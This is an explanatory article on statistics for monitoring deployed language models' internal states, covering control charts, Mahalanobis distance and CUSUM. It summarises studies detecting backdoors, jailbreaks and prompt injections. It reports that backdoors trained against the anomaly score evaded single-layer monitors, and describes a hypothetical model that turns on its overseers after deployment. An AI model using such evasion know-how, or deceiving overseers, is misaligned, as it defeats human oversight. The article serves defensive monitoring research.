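# Choosing anomaly statistics for monitoring the internal states of deployed AI models

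## What a monitor of internal states does

An AI model computes many intermediate numbers as it turns input text into output text. A monitor of internal states reads some of these numbers while the model runs, compares them with a record of normal operation, and raises an alarm when they look unusual. An anomaly statistic is the rule that turns the numbers into one score, with higher scores meaning more unusual. The two main families are control-chart statistics and surprise. Control-chart statistics come from industrial quality control and measure how far a process has moved from its usual condition. Surprise measures how improbable a state is under a probability model fitted to normal states.

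Operators monitor deployed systems because testing before release cannot cover everything users will send. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on the practice and describes a basic design that captures a system's inputs and predictions and looks for deviations from expected behaviour. A model's internal states arise between its input and its output. They are worth monitoring when neither the input nor the output looks suspicious, or when the operator wants to intervene before there is any output.

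### One request, from prompt to alarm

Suppose a user sends a request to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each list then passes through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the token's original list plus everything that earlier layers have added. Attention heads in each layer also copy information from one token's stream into another's, so the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole request. The numbers in the stream are called activations, and the activations of one token, at one or more layers, make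 up an internal state.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor for this model and three others of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It looks only at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written a word of its answer. At each layer it takes the stream after the layer minus the stream before it, which leaves 32 lists of 4,096 differences, or 131,072 numbers. It scores each list by its distance from the average list on normal requests, giving extra weight to numbers that usually barely move. The 32 layer scores then go into one final distance that allows for layers whose scores tend to rise and fall together. (Both steps use a form of Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for spread and, in the second step, for correlation.)

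The monitor raises an alarm when that final distance exceeds a control limit. Min and colleagues set the limit from a reference set of 200 clean requests. They scored each request with that request left out of the final fit, and put the limit where 10% of the scores would exceed it. When a new request scores above the limit, the model abstains and the user gets a stock fallback message; otherwise the user gets the model's answer unaltered. On other clean requests, the false alarm rate was 12–16% rather than 10%. The tests used models with backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to lie dormant until a trigger appears. On two of the four models, the monitor missed fewer than 1% of the triggered requests on average. Turning away roughly one harmless request in seven would still be a serious drawback for a public chatbot.

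Reading a model's internal states on a live server takes some engineering, because the server mixes many users' requests into one batch and reshuffles the batch at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that matches each row of numbers to its request and token at every step. A monitor can then run inline or asynchronously. An inline monitor scores the state during generation and can let the request continue, flag it or abort it. An asynchronous monitor scores copies from a queue and writes the results to a log, so the user doesn't wait any longer. When an inline monitor aborts a request on vLLM, a common serving engine, the model usually outputs at least one more token after the alarm.

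Operators choose how to respond to an alarm separately from the statistic, and that choice changes how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that sends a request to a larger language model for a verdict only when the probe's score is uncertain. With fewer than 10% of requests sent on, the probe and language model together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) recommend a milder response for their own monitor of AI agents, using the score to decide which runs a person reviews first.

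### What the monitor reads

A feature is any number that a monitor computes from an internal state and feeds to the statistic. Raw activations are the simplest kind. Naagarajan and Streif take them from the last layer at each step of an agent's run, which gives 3,584 to 8,192 numbers per step, depending on the model. Layer-to-layer differences, as in the walk-through above, record what each layer changed instead of the accumulated total. The argument for them is that ordinary processing changes the state in small, regular steps, so a sudden redirection should appear as a jump.

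Raw activations are hard to read because one concept is usually spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo this by rewriting the activations as a few active entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) computes the latents as **z** = ReLU(W**x** + **b**), where **x** is the list of activations and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A second matrix D then rebuilds the activations as D**z**. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt copy and the total size of the latents, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionary has 65,536 latents for 4,096 activations at a single layer. Covering more layers adds to the total, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026), which uses one autoencoder after each of 26 layers, has 425,984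 latents.

Attribution features measure how much a part of the model influences its answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, estimate how much the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if they replaced one attention head's output with its average. A head may be very active without affecting the answer, and only an attribution feature would show this. However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

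### Monitoring without examples of failure

Most activation monitors that companies describe in their own products are probes rather than anomaly statistics. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of what it should detect. Kramár and colleagues' work on cyber-attack requests informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) trains one for a model of 501 billion parameters on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. Anomaly statistics have no comparable record at that scale, and nearly all direct tests of them are on open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

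Where labels exist, they help. Min and colleagues compared their monitor with a supervised detector trained separately for each model and each kind of jailbreak, a prompt that talks a model out of its safety training. The supervised detector came out ahead on every model, by 0.16 in AUROC on Llama-3-8B and by 0.03 on the largest model. (AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

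A monitor cannot be trained on examples of a failure that has not yet happened. Johnston and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the easier one, an operator collects bad cases as they turn up and improves the detector over time. In the harder one, the detector has to catch the behaviour the first time it appears, and it can be trained only on trusted data, meaning reference examples that someone has checked and believes free of that behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif point out that a company can often tell from later outcomes which agent runs succeeded, while silent failures never get a label. They train their monitor only on successful runs, and on their customer-service tasks it did better than a supervised probe on the same activations. The same reasoning appears outside work on activations. *Hodoscope* (2026), a system that selects AI actions for human review, uses no predefined categories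 of misbehaviour so that it can find kinds that no rule or judge covers.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Adding many normal examples, instead of keeping the two classes equal, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for both spam and dishonest answers. Training probes on so few positive examples reduces the need for anomaly statistics but doesn't eliminate it, because a probe still needs a first verified case. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, so the spam results may not carry over to harder concepts.

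Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, first proposed using this idea for AI oversight in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), posted in November 2022. He imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Christiano proposes finding the "normal reason" for the prediction on trusted cases, then checking whether that reason still explains the prediction in each new case. He hoped this would also expose a model that behaves well in training and turns on its overseers once deployed, since different mechanisms would produce the good and bad behaviour. He recognised that the main weakness is false alarms. If no one tried to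 rob the vault in the trusted cases, the detector flags a clever new defence of the diamond as readily as a theft, because the diamond is then safe for an abnormal reason. One commenter on the post argued that the important cases are typically ones where we want to act for unusual reasons. Christiano's "reasons" still have no agreed formal definition, and the statistics used today are a much cruder substitute.

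### Unusual input, unusual state, dangerous state

A request can be odd without putting the model in an odd state, and the model can be in an odd state without anything bad happening. Christiano's post covers the first case and its reverse, in which a model handles an ordinary input abnormally, as when an everyday phrase triggers a backdoor.

Typos can put a model in an unusual internal state without posing any danger. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories with no misspellings, then fed it stories with a typo in every word. Nearly 30% more latents activated in its sixth layer. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern on exam questions, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words had typos, so the unusual state did indicate worse answers. Successful jailbreaks also register as unusual in the same analysis, and a high score alone does not distinguish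 a jailbreak from a misspelled input.

A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They fitted an anomaly detector to easy Alice questions only, and it separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that such detectors were partly detecting the unfamiliar name. They rebuilt the task with 32 names, so that the test prompts for both kinds of behaviour used names absent from the trusted data. Detection got worse on most of the datasets, often much worse, so some of the original success came from detecting an unusual input.

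The most worrying case is a dangerous state that is not unusual. In one of Min and colleagues' backdoored copies of Llama-3, the bad behaviour also appeared in answers to clean requests. Normal and triggered states nearly overlapped, and 77% of the attacks got through. Min and colleagues leave this model out of their main average because it breaks their method's assumption that the backdoor stays hidden on clean inputs. That is fair when describing the method, but an operator would not know in advance which kind of model they had. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, names the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the field's core problems.

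### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 requests, 50 of which contain what the operator wants to detect. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be detected | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 95 of 950, or 10% per request. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that raise no alarm, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by bad cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, while the other two rates need not change with it.

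Alfano and colleagues report that their probe catches 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation within a conversation. The probe's limit is set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation set. Because the first figure is per chunk and the second is per conversation, they do not belong together in a table like the one above.

Mallen and colleagues chose to report AUROC because it needs no control limit. AUROC is the share of all pairings of a bad case with a normal one, here 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, in which the bad case has the higher score. The table shows the order of only some pairs. The 40 detected bad cases outscore the 855 normal cases that raised no alarm, which puts 34,200 pairs in the right order, and the 10 missed cases score below the 95 false alarms, which puts 950 in the wrong order. Depending on the remaining pairs, the AUROC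 could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. Conversely, a single AUROC is compatible with very different error rates at the limit an operator picks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor has identified malicious content, and that a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can lower an agent's success once its verdicts trigger interventions.

All these measures require a score. The statistic that produces it must measure either how far an internal state is from normal or how improbable it is. The two often agree, but not always. If half of the normal traffic is computer code and half is French conversation, a state midway between the two may be close to the overall average even though almost no normal request produces it.

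## Control limits on a single internal state

A control chart plots one measurement over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside set limits. Walter Shewhart developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. In the standard form, described in IEEE's *Control charts*, the centre line is the process average and the limits are three standard deviations above and below it. If the measurement follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a normal observation falls outside the limits 0.27% of the time, according to the manual of the statistics software Analyse-it. That is one false alarm in about 370 normal observations, a number that statisticians call the average run length. At this rate, a factory that measures one part an hour would have a false alarm about every fifteen days, while a language model that writes 50 tokens a second and is checked at every token would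 have one about every seven seconds.

Control charts work in two phases. In Phase I, the operator collects reference data, checks that the process was stable, and computes the limits. In Phase II, the limits stay fixed and the operator compares each new observation with them. For a deployed AI model, Phase I means running the model on a reference set and recording its internal states, and Phase II means monitoring live traffic. Shewhart's chart handles a single measurement, but an internal state has thousands of features. A monitor can chart each feature separately or combine them into one distance and chart that.

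### A limit for every feature

Suppose a monitor reads 16,384 sparse-autoencoder latents that are independent and Gaussian. With limits at three sigma (standard deviations), each normal token would produce an average of 16,384 × 0.0027, or about 44, false alarms. This is the problem of multiple testing, in which rare events become likely when there are enough tests. The operator can either widen the limits or count the alarms and react only to an unusual count. Under the Gaussian assumption, limits at about five sigma would reduce the chance of any false alarm on a normal token to 1%. Each latent would then cross its limits about six times in ten million tokens, so checking such a limit without the Gaussian assumption would take well over a million reference tokens.

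Real latents are far from Gaussian, because most of them are zero on almost every token. If a latent is active on a share *q* of tokens and always has the same value when active, that value lies √((1−*q*)/*q*) standard deviations above the latent's mean. This distance is more than three standard deviations whenever *q* is below 10%, and about 32 for a latent active on one token in a thousand. A three-sigma chart would therefore raise an alarm every time such a latent activated, and five-sigma limits would not help much.

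Range monitors set limits without using standard deviations. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a version that records the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training data and warns when any neuron leaves its range. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an older design that checks combinations of neurons. It records which neurons in one layer are on for each correctly classified training image, and warns when a new on-off pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a set number of neurons.

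On handwritten digits, a monitor of 40 neurons that required an exact match with a stored pattern flagged 7.66% of ordinary validation images. Allowing two differences cut that to 0.6%, and the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from 11% to 32%. But storing patterns doesn't scale. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of their data structure at around 200 neurons, and even without that limit, almost every token would have a new pattern if there were thousands of latents.

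Cheng tested such monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that plots a vehicle's path from camera images. The best monitor still gave false warnings on 0.62% of ordinary inputs. Cheng then widened the stored patterns or ranges to cover every value that a small disturbance of a training input could produce. This cut false warnings to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before. Some other monitors gave no false warnings, but they hardly ever gave any warnings.

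The other remedy is to count the neurons whose values fall outside their normal ranges. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) gives each neuron a range that excludes, for example, the lowest and highest 1% of its normal values. One suggested limit for the count is 10% of all monitored neurons. With these ranges and 2,000 neurons, a normal input puts an average of 40 neurons out of range. If the neurons were independent, a count of 200 would be about 25 standard deviations above that average. But neurons in a real network leave their ranges together, so normal counts vary much more, and the operator has to estimate their spread from the reference set.

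On twelve tabular datasets, the count had an average AUROC of at least 0.79, against 0.76 for the best competing method. On city sounds, with gunshots as the anomaly, it reached 0.91 against 0.80. Using the strict minimum and maximum as the range lowered both the false-alarm rate and the AUROC. Even with an untrained network, the count did better than nearly all competitors on the tabular data. An untrained network has learned nothing about its task, so the count can only have detected unusual inputs there. Hinkamp and colleagues did not test language models.

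For sparse autoencoders, the natural version of this score is the number of active latents that were never active in the reference set. How to interpret this count depends on the size of that set. If a dictionary has 2,000 latents that each activate on one token in a million, and the reference set has 100,000 tokens, each of these latents has a 90% chance of being absent from the reference set. A normal token then activates an unseen latent only 0.18% of the time, but a normal request of 500 tokens does so about 60% of the time. An alarm on any new latent would therefore be tolerable when checking single tokens but useless when checking whole requests. Suresh and colleagues found that typos can also raise the number of active latents, so a high count may have a harmless cause.

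Subset scanning lies between watching single features and counting all of them. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, first turn each activation into a p-value, which in the simplest version is the share of reference activations at least as large. On normal data, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them should be below 0.05. If *N* is the number of p-values and *N*α the number below a threshold α, the score is

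|*N*α − *N*α̂| / √(*N*α̂(1 − α)), where *N*α̂ = *N* × α is the number expected below the threshold.

With 4,096 activations and α = 0.05, the expected number of p-values below the threshold is 205, with a standard deviation of 14. If 300 were below it, the score would be 6.8. The scan tries several values of α and looks for the group of activations and sentences with the highest score. Sorting the candidates by their share of small p-values makes this search feasible because the scan doesn't have to try every possible group.

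Rateike and colleagues tested the scan on 800 statements about cities, of which 10% were false. On layer 20 of OPT, an open language model with 6.7 billion parameters, one version of the scan found 61% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false. A supervised classifier trained on false statements about other topics found 74%, and 33% of the statements it flagged were false. On BERT, an older and much smaller model, about 10% of the statements the scan flagged were false, no better than flagging at random. The scan scores a whole batch of sentences together, so it is better suited to auditing past logs than to monitoring live requests. Because it always picks the most extreme group, even normal batches get high scores, so the operator would have to set the limit by running the same search on normal batches.

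### Distances that account for correlation

Separate limits ignore how features move together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account, and its square, Hotelling's T², is the usual way to extend a control chart to many measurements, as the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* explains. The formula is

T² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

where **x** is the list of features, **μ** is their mean in the reference set, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair.

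Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Because they usually rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 3.8 and their difference has a variance of 0.2. T² is the squared sum divided by 3.8 plus the squared difference divided by 0.2. At (+2, +2) the sum is 4 and the difference is 0, so T² is 16/3.8, or about 4.2. At (+2, −2) the sum is 0 and the difference is 4, so T² is 16/0.2, or 80. For two Gaussian features, a T² limit of 11.8 gives the same 0.27% false-alarm rate as three-sigma limits do for one. The point (+2, −2) is far beyond that limit, although each feature is within its own three-sigma limits.

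The diagonal version of the distance leaves out the correlations. It divides each feature's deviation by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Both points then score 8, so the monitor does not distinguish the common state from the nearly impossible one.

Evidence from other fields favours the full Mahalanobis distance where there is enough data to fit it. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) compares several distances for detecting faults in robots' behaviour, and the full Mahalanobis distance does better than the diagonal version or plain distances. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) presents a detector that uses one covariance matrix for all the channels of a many-channel time series. A stretch of data that breaks the usual relation between channels therefore scores high even when each channel is within its normal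 range.

A single mean is a poor summary of traffic that comes in distinct kinds, such as code and French conversation. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) handles a similar case in a guardrail model, which classifies requests as safe or unsafe. It computes one mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix, then scores a request by its distance to the nearer mean. A request midway between the two classes can then be far from both means.

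### Too few examples for the covariance

The covariance matrix of 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the operator has 200 reference requests, the reference states vary in at most 199 directions. Their variance in every other direction is zero, so **Σ** has no inverse and T² cannot be computed. Even with somewhat more examples than features, some directions will by chance show far too little variance, so harmless new states will get very high T² scores.

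The standard repair is shrinkage, which replaces the measured covariance matrix **S** with a weighted average, (1 − λ)**S** + λ*v***I**, where **I** is the identity matrix and *v* is the average variance. The added term gives every direction some variance. In the two-feature example, λ = 0.5 reduces the correlation from 0.9 to 0.45 and changes the two points' scores from 4.2 and 80 to 5.5 and 14.5. At λ = 1, both points score 8, as in the diagonal version. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses λ from the data and shrinks more when there are few examples relative to the number of features.

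The amount of shrinkage needed varies widely. One of the time-series detectors in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* keeps 95% of the weight on the measured covariance. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) combines six features of a model's behaviour and internal states into one score, with 150 rows of data to estimate their covariance. In one of its tests, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage gave λ = 0.79, and switching from plain Euclidean distance to Mahalanobis distance changed the result only from −0.149 to −0.147. A monitor that reports a Mahalanobis distance from few examples may therefore make little use of the correlations between features.

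Another approach is to reduce the number of features first. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, keeps only the directions in which a language model's states vary most, then also applies shrinkage. It fits a second distribution to known malicious prompts, so it needs examples of attacks. Keeping only the most variable directions is liable to discard the features most useful for anomaly detection. Min and colleagues found that the most telling anomalies appeared in features that hardly vary on clean requests.

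### Sum or maximum

T² and its diagonal version add up evidence from all features, while separate limits on each feature depend only on the most extreme one, so the two approaches detect different changes. For 4,096 independent Gaussian features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the sum of squares on normal states has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. If one feature shifts by six sigma, the sum rises by 36 on average, well within its ordinary variation. Separate limits easily detect this shift, because a limit of 4.7 sigma on each feature is enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per state. If every feature shifts by a quarter of a sigma, no single feature looks unusual, but the sum rises by 256 on average, or about 2.8 standard deviations.

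With both limits set for 1% false alarms per state, the chances of detection work out as follows.

| Change in the state | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 6 sigma | 3% | 90% |
| All features shift by 0.25 sigma | 67% | 2% |

An operator who doesn't know what form the danger will take has a reason to run both, with each limit somewhat wider to keep the total false-alarm rate the same.

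If every pair of features has a correlation of just 0.1, the maximum hardly changes, but the diagonal sum varies much more. It still averages 4,096 on normal states, but its standard deviation grows from 90 to 586 because the features now tend to be extreme together. The rise of 256 is then less than half a standard deviation, so the diagonal sum does not detect it either.

How much the full T² rises depends on the direction of the shift. If the operator knows the covariance, the standard deviation of T² stays at about 90. When all features shift by a quarter of a sigma in the same direction, T² rises by less than 1, because normal states often move that way. If half of them shift up and half down, it rises by 284, or about three standard deviations, which makes the shift noticeable. T² can also detect a shift in a single feature if the other features normally predict it well. When they account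 for 99% of its variance, a six-sigma shift in that feature alone adds 3,600. T² is only this sensitive to both kinds of shift with a good estimate of the covariance, and shrinkage loses some of that sensitivity.

### Setting the limit without a Gaussian assumption

A limit set from the reference requests' own scores tends to be too low, because the same requests were used to estimate the mean and covariance. For this reason, the manual for the statistics software JMP gives different formulas for T² limits in Phase I and Phase II. With 200 reference requests and 32 Gaussian features, the reference requests have an average T² of 31.8 under their own fit, while new normal requests average 38.6. An operator who set the limit at the 90th percentile of the reference scores would therefore get more than 10% false alarms. Scoring each reference request against a mean and covariance estimated without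 it removes most of this bias.

The formulas also assume Gaussian features. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) avoids that assumption by using ranks. The method takes the activations of a layer near the network's output and computes a data depth, which measures how central a state is among the reference states. One of the depths used is 1/(1 + T²), while others need no covariance matrix. Halfspace depth, for example, is the smallest share of reference states on one side of any hyperplane through the new state. The chart plots the share of reference states that are no more central than the new one, and raises an alarm when that share is 5% or less. By construction, 5% of the reference states fall below the limit, whatever their distribution.

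The charts did much worse on normal states outside the reference set. Malinovskaya and colleagues tested them on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, with a separate reference set for each class. The anomalies were images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, which belong to none of the ten classes. With 2,000 reference images per class, the chart based on T² caught 92% of the anomalies but also flagged 51% of ordinary test images. With 4,000 per class, it caught 79% and flagged 34%. Projection depth, which allows for skewed distributions, was the best choice overall, but it still flagged 31% of ordinary images with 4,000 reference images per class.

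Some of these alarms came from misclassified images. The chart compares such images with the wrong class, and it flagged around nine in ten of them. Those alarms are arguably useful, but with 4,000 reference images per class, the T² chart also flagged 29% of the images that the network classified correctly. The reference sets are probably the cause. Malinovskaya and colleagues filled them with the training images on which the network was most confident, so ordinary images looked unusual by comparison. Larger sets had to include less clear-cut images, and they produced fewer false alarms. Ranking the T² scores cannot be the cause, because it leaves their order unchanged.

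### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

The monitor by Min and colleagues that served as an example earlier, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, uses both versions of Mahalanobis distance and puts each where the data can support it. For the 4,096 differences between one layer and the next, 200 clean requests are far too few to estimate correlations, so the monitor uses the diagonal version:

*s*ₗ = √ Σⱼ ((δₗⱼ − μₗⱼ)/σₗⱼ)²

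Here δₗⱼ is the change in the *j*-th number at layer *l*, and μₗⱼ and σₗⱼ are its mean and standard deviation on the clean requests. The final distance, which combines the layer scores, can use the full version because it has only one standardised score per layer, or 28 to 48 depending on the model, and 200 examples are enough to estimate their covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama-3, including attention entropy and the size of the activations, and chose layer differences because they best separated triggered from clean requests.

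The backdoor tests combined four models, two kinds of bad behaviour (negative answers and refusals) and seven kinds of trigger, such as an inserted word, a prefix or a particular writing style, for a total of 56 backdoored models. Min and colleagues also ran a simpler monitor that uses only the third-from-last layer. The table gives averages over each model's 14 backdoors, with false alarms counted per request.

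| Model | Missed, all layers | Missed, one layer | False alarms, all layers | False alarms, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

(Without the two copies, one of Llama-3 and one of Qwen2.5-14B, whose bad behaviour also shows on clean requests, the all-layer monitor missed 4.2% and 1.3% on those models.)

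The contrast between sum and maximum also applies across layers. On Llama-3, the all-layer monitor missed one refusal backdoor 30% of the time and the single-layer monitor missed it only 0.5% of the time, because the signal was strong in one layer and the others diluted it. For another refusal backdoor on the same model, the all-layer monitor missed 5.5% and the single-layer monitor missed 41.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer monitor missed 70% of one attack that the all-layer monitor caught every time. Watching a single layer would work well if the operator knew which one to choose, but the best layer ranged from the fourth to the forty-sixth depending on the model and the trigger.

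Monitoring all layers also makes evasion harder. Min and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama-3 while penalizing high anomaly scores, as an attacker who knew the method might. At a moderate penalty, the single-layer monitor missed 97%, 98.5% and 35% of three attacks, while the all-layer monitor missed 15.5%, 2% and 0%. At a stronger penalty, the all-layer monitor missed 76.5% of the third attack, so a determined attacker can evade it too.

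On the four models without backdoors, the same procedure detected jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model has to process) at these rates.

| Detected | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" role-play jailbreak | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softer role-play jailbreak | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Jailbreak with a gibberish suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
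| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Text instruction hidden in an email or a coding question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code hidden in an email | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code hidden in a coding question | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

False alarms ran at 13–22% per request in the jailbreak tests and 13–19% in the injection tests.

These are high detection rates for a monitor built without examples of attacks, but unusual input probably explains part of them. The jailbreaks with gibberish suffixes and "do anything now" instructions had their largest effect in the first six layers, close to the raw text. The hidden text instructions were harmless in themselves, but one that asked the model to answer in a cipher raised the score on Llama-3 from 3.5 to 19.0, against a limit of about 5.2. When attackers hid malicious code in a question that was already about code,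 the monitor on Llama-3 missed more than half the cases. In one of them, the request scored 3.7 with the malicious code and 4.2 without it. Min and colleagues ruled out the possibility that longer prompts simply score higher, since the longer text injections raised the score less than the shorter ones.

In the backdoor tests, the false-alarm rate was below the 10% target for only two of the 56 backdoored models. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation with 200 examples, but chance should produce errors in both directions. A likely contributor is that they left each request out only when fitting the covariance of the layer scores, and still used all 200 requests to compute the means and standard deviations of the 4,096 differences. If those differences were independent and Gaussian, this would make each layer's sum of squares about 83 higher for a new normal request than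 for a reference request, or nearly one standard deviation. The effect would be smaller relative to the spread if the features were correlated. Holding out requests at both stages would be an easy way to check this explanation.

The distance also misses changes that scatter states instead of moving them in a consistent direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the layer scores varied about one and a half times as much for wrong answers as for right ones, in the layers where the difference was significant. But the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.48 to 0.58 across the three models tested, close to guessing. All of these results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

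Every statistic described so far ignores the order in which observations arrive. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its handbook that a process can be out of control even when every point is inside the limits. Its example is a chart on which the first 25 of 30 points lie above the centre line and the last five lie below it. No limit on single points will catch that change, but CUSUM and EWMA charts can, because they combine each observation with earlier ones.

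## Charts that accumulate evidence over time

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they amount to evidence of a change. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The operator first uses the reference set to standardise the anomaly score, so that normal scores *z* have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each observation, the running sum becomes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

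and the chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a control limit *h*. The slack *k* is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Because normal scores average 0, the sum loses *k* per observation on average and keeps returning to zero. If the scores begin to average more than *k*, it climbs. Without the reset at zero, a long quiet period would push the sum far below zero, and a later change would have to make up all that ground before an alarm. This version detects only upward shifts, so a two-sided chart runs a second sum with the sign of *z* reversed.

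EWMA, the exponentially weighted moving average, replaces the sum with an average that gradually forgets:

*E*ₜ = λ*z*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the latest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of this average settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is one third for λ = 0.2. A limit of three standard deviations therefore triggers an alarm when the average rises above +1 or falls below −1.

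Operators judge these charts by their average run length between false alarms and by their detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm. An observation can be a token, an agent step, a conversation turn or a whole request. The table compares three two-sided charts on independent Gaussian scores. The CUSUM uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and the EWMA uses the settings above.

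| Chart | Average run length | Mean delay for a lasting 1-sigma shift | Single 4-sigma spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 3 sigma | 370 | 44 | Alarm |
| CUSUM | 465 | 10 | No alarm |
| EWMA | 560 | 11 | No alarm |

The Shewhart chart is slow to detect the lasting shift because each shifted score has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit. But it always detects the spike. If the other two charts start at zero, the spike raises the CUSUM to 3.5 and the EWMA to 0.8, both short of their limits. Ordinary variation in the next few scores would still carry the CUSUM over its limit about one time in eight. An operator who worries about both kinds of change can run a Shewhart limit alongside the CUSUM.

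The advantage of accumulation grows when false alarms have to be rare. Suppose a monitor checks every token for upward shifts only and is allowed one false alarm per million normal tokens. A Shewhart limit would need to be 4.75 sigma, and a lasting one-sigma shift would then take more than 11,000 tokens to detect. A CUSUM with a limit *h* of about 12 has the same false alarm rate and detects the shift in about 24 tokens. Raising *h* by one multiplies the average number of normal tokens between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds two tokens to the delay.

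### The shortest possible delay

Gary Lorden published a lower bound on the delay in 1971. If γ is the average run length, then for large γ

delay ≥ ln(γ) / *D*

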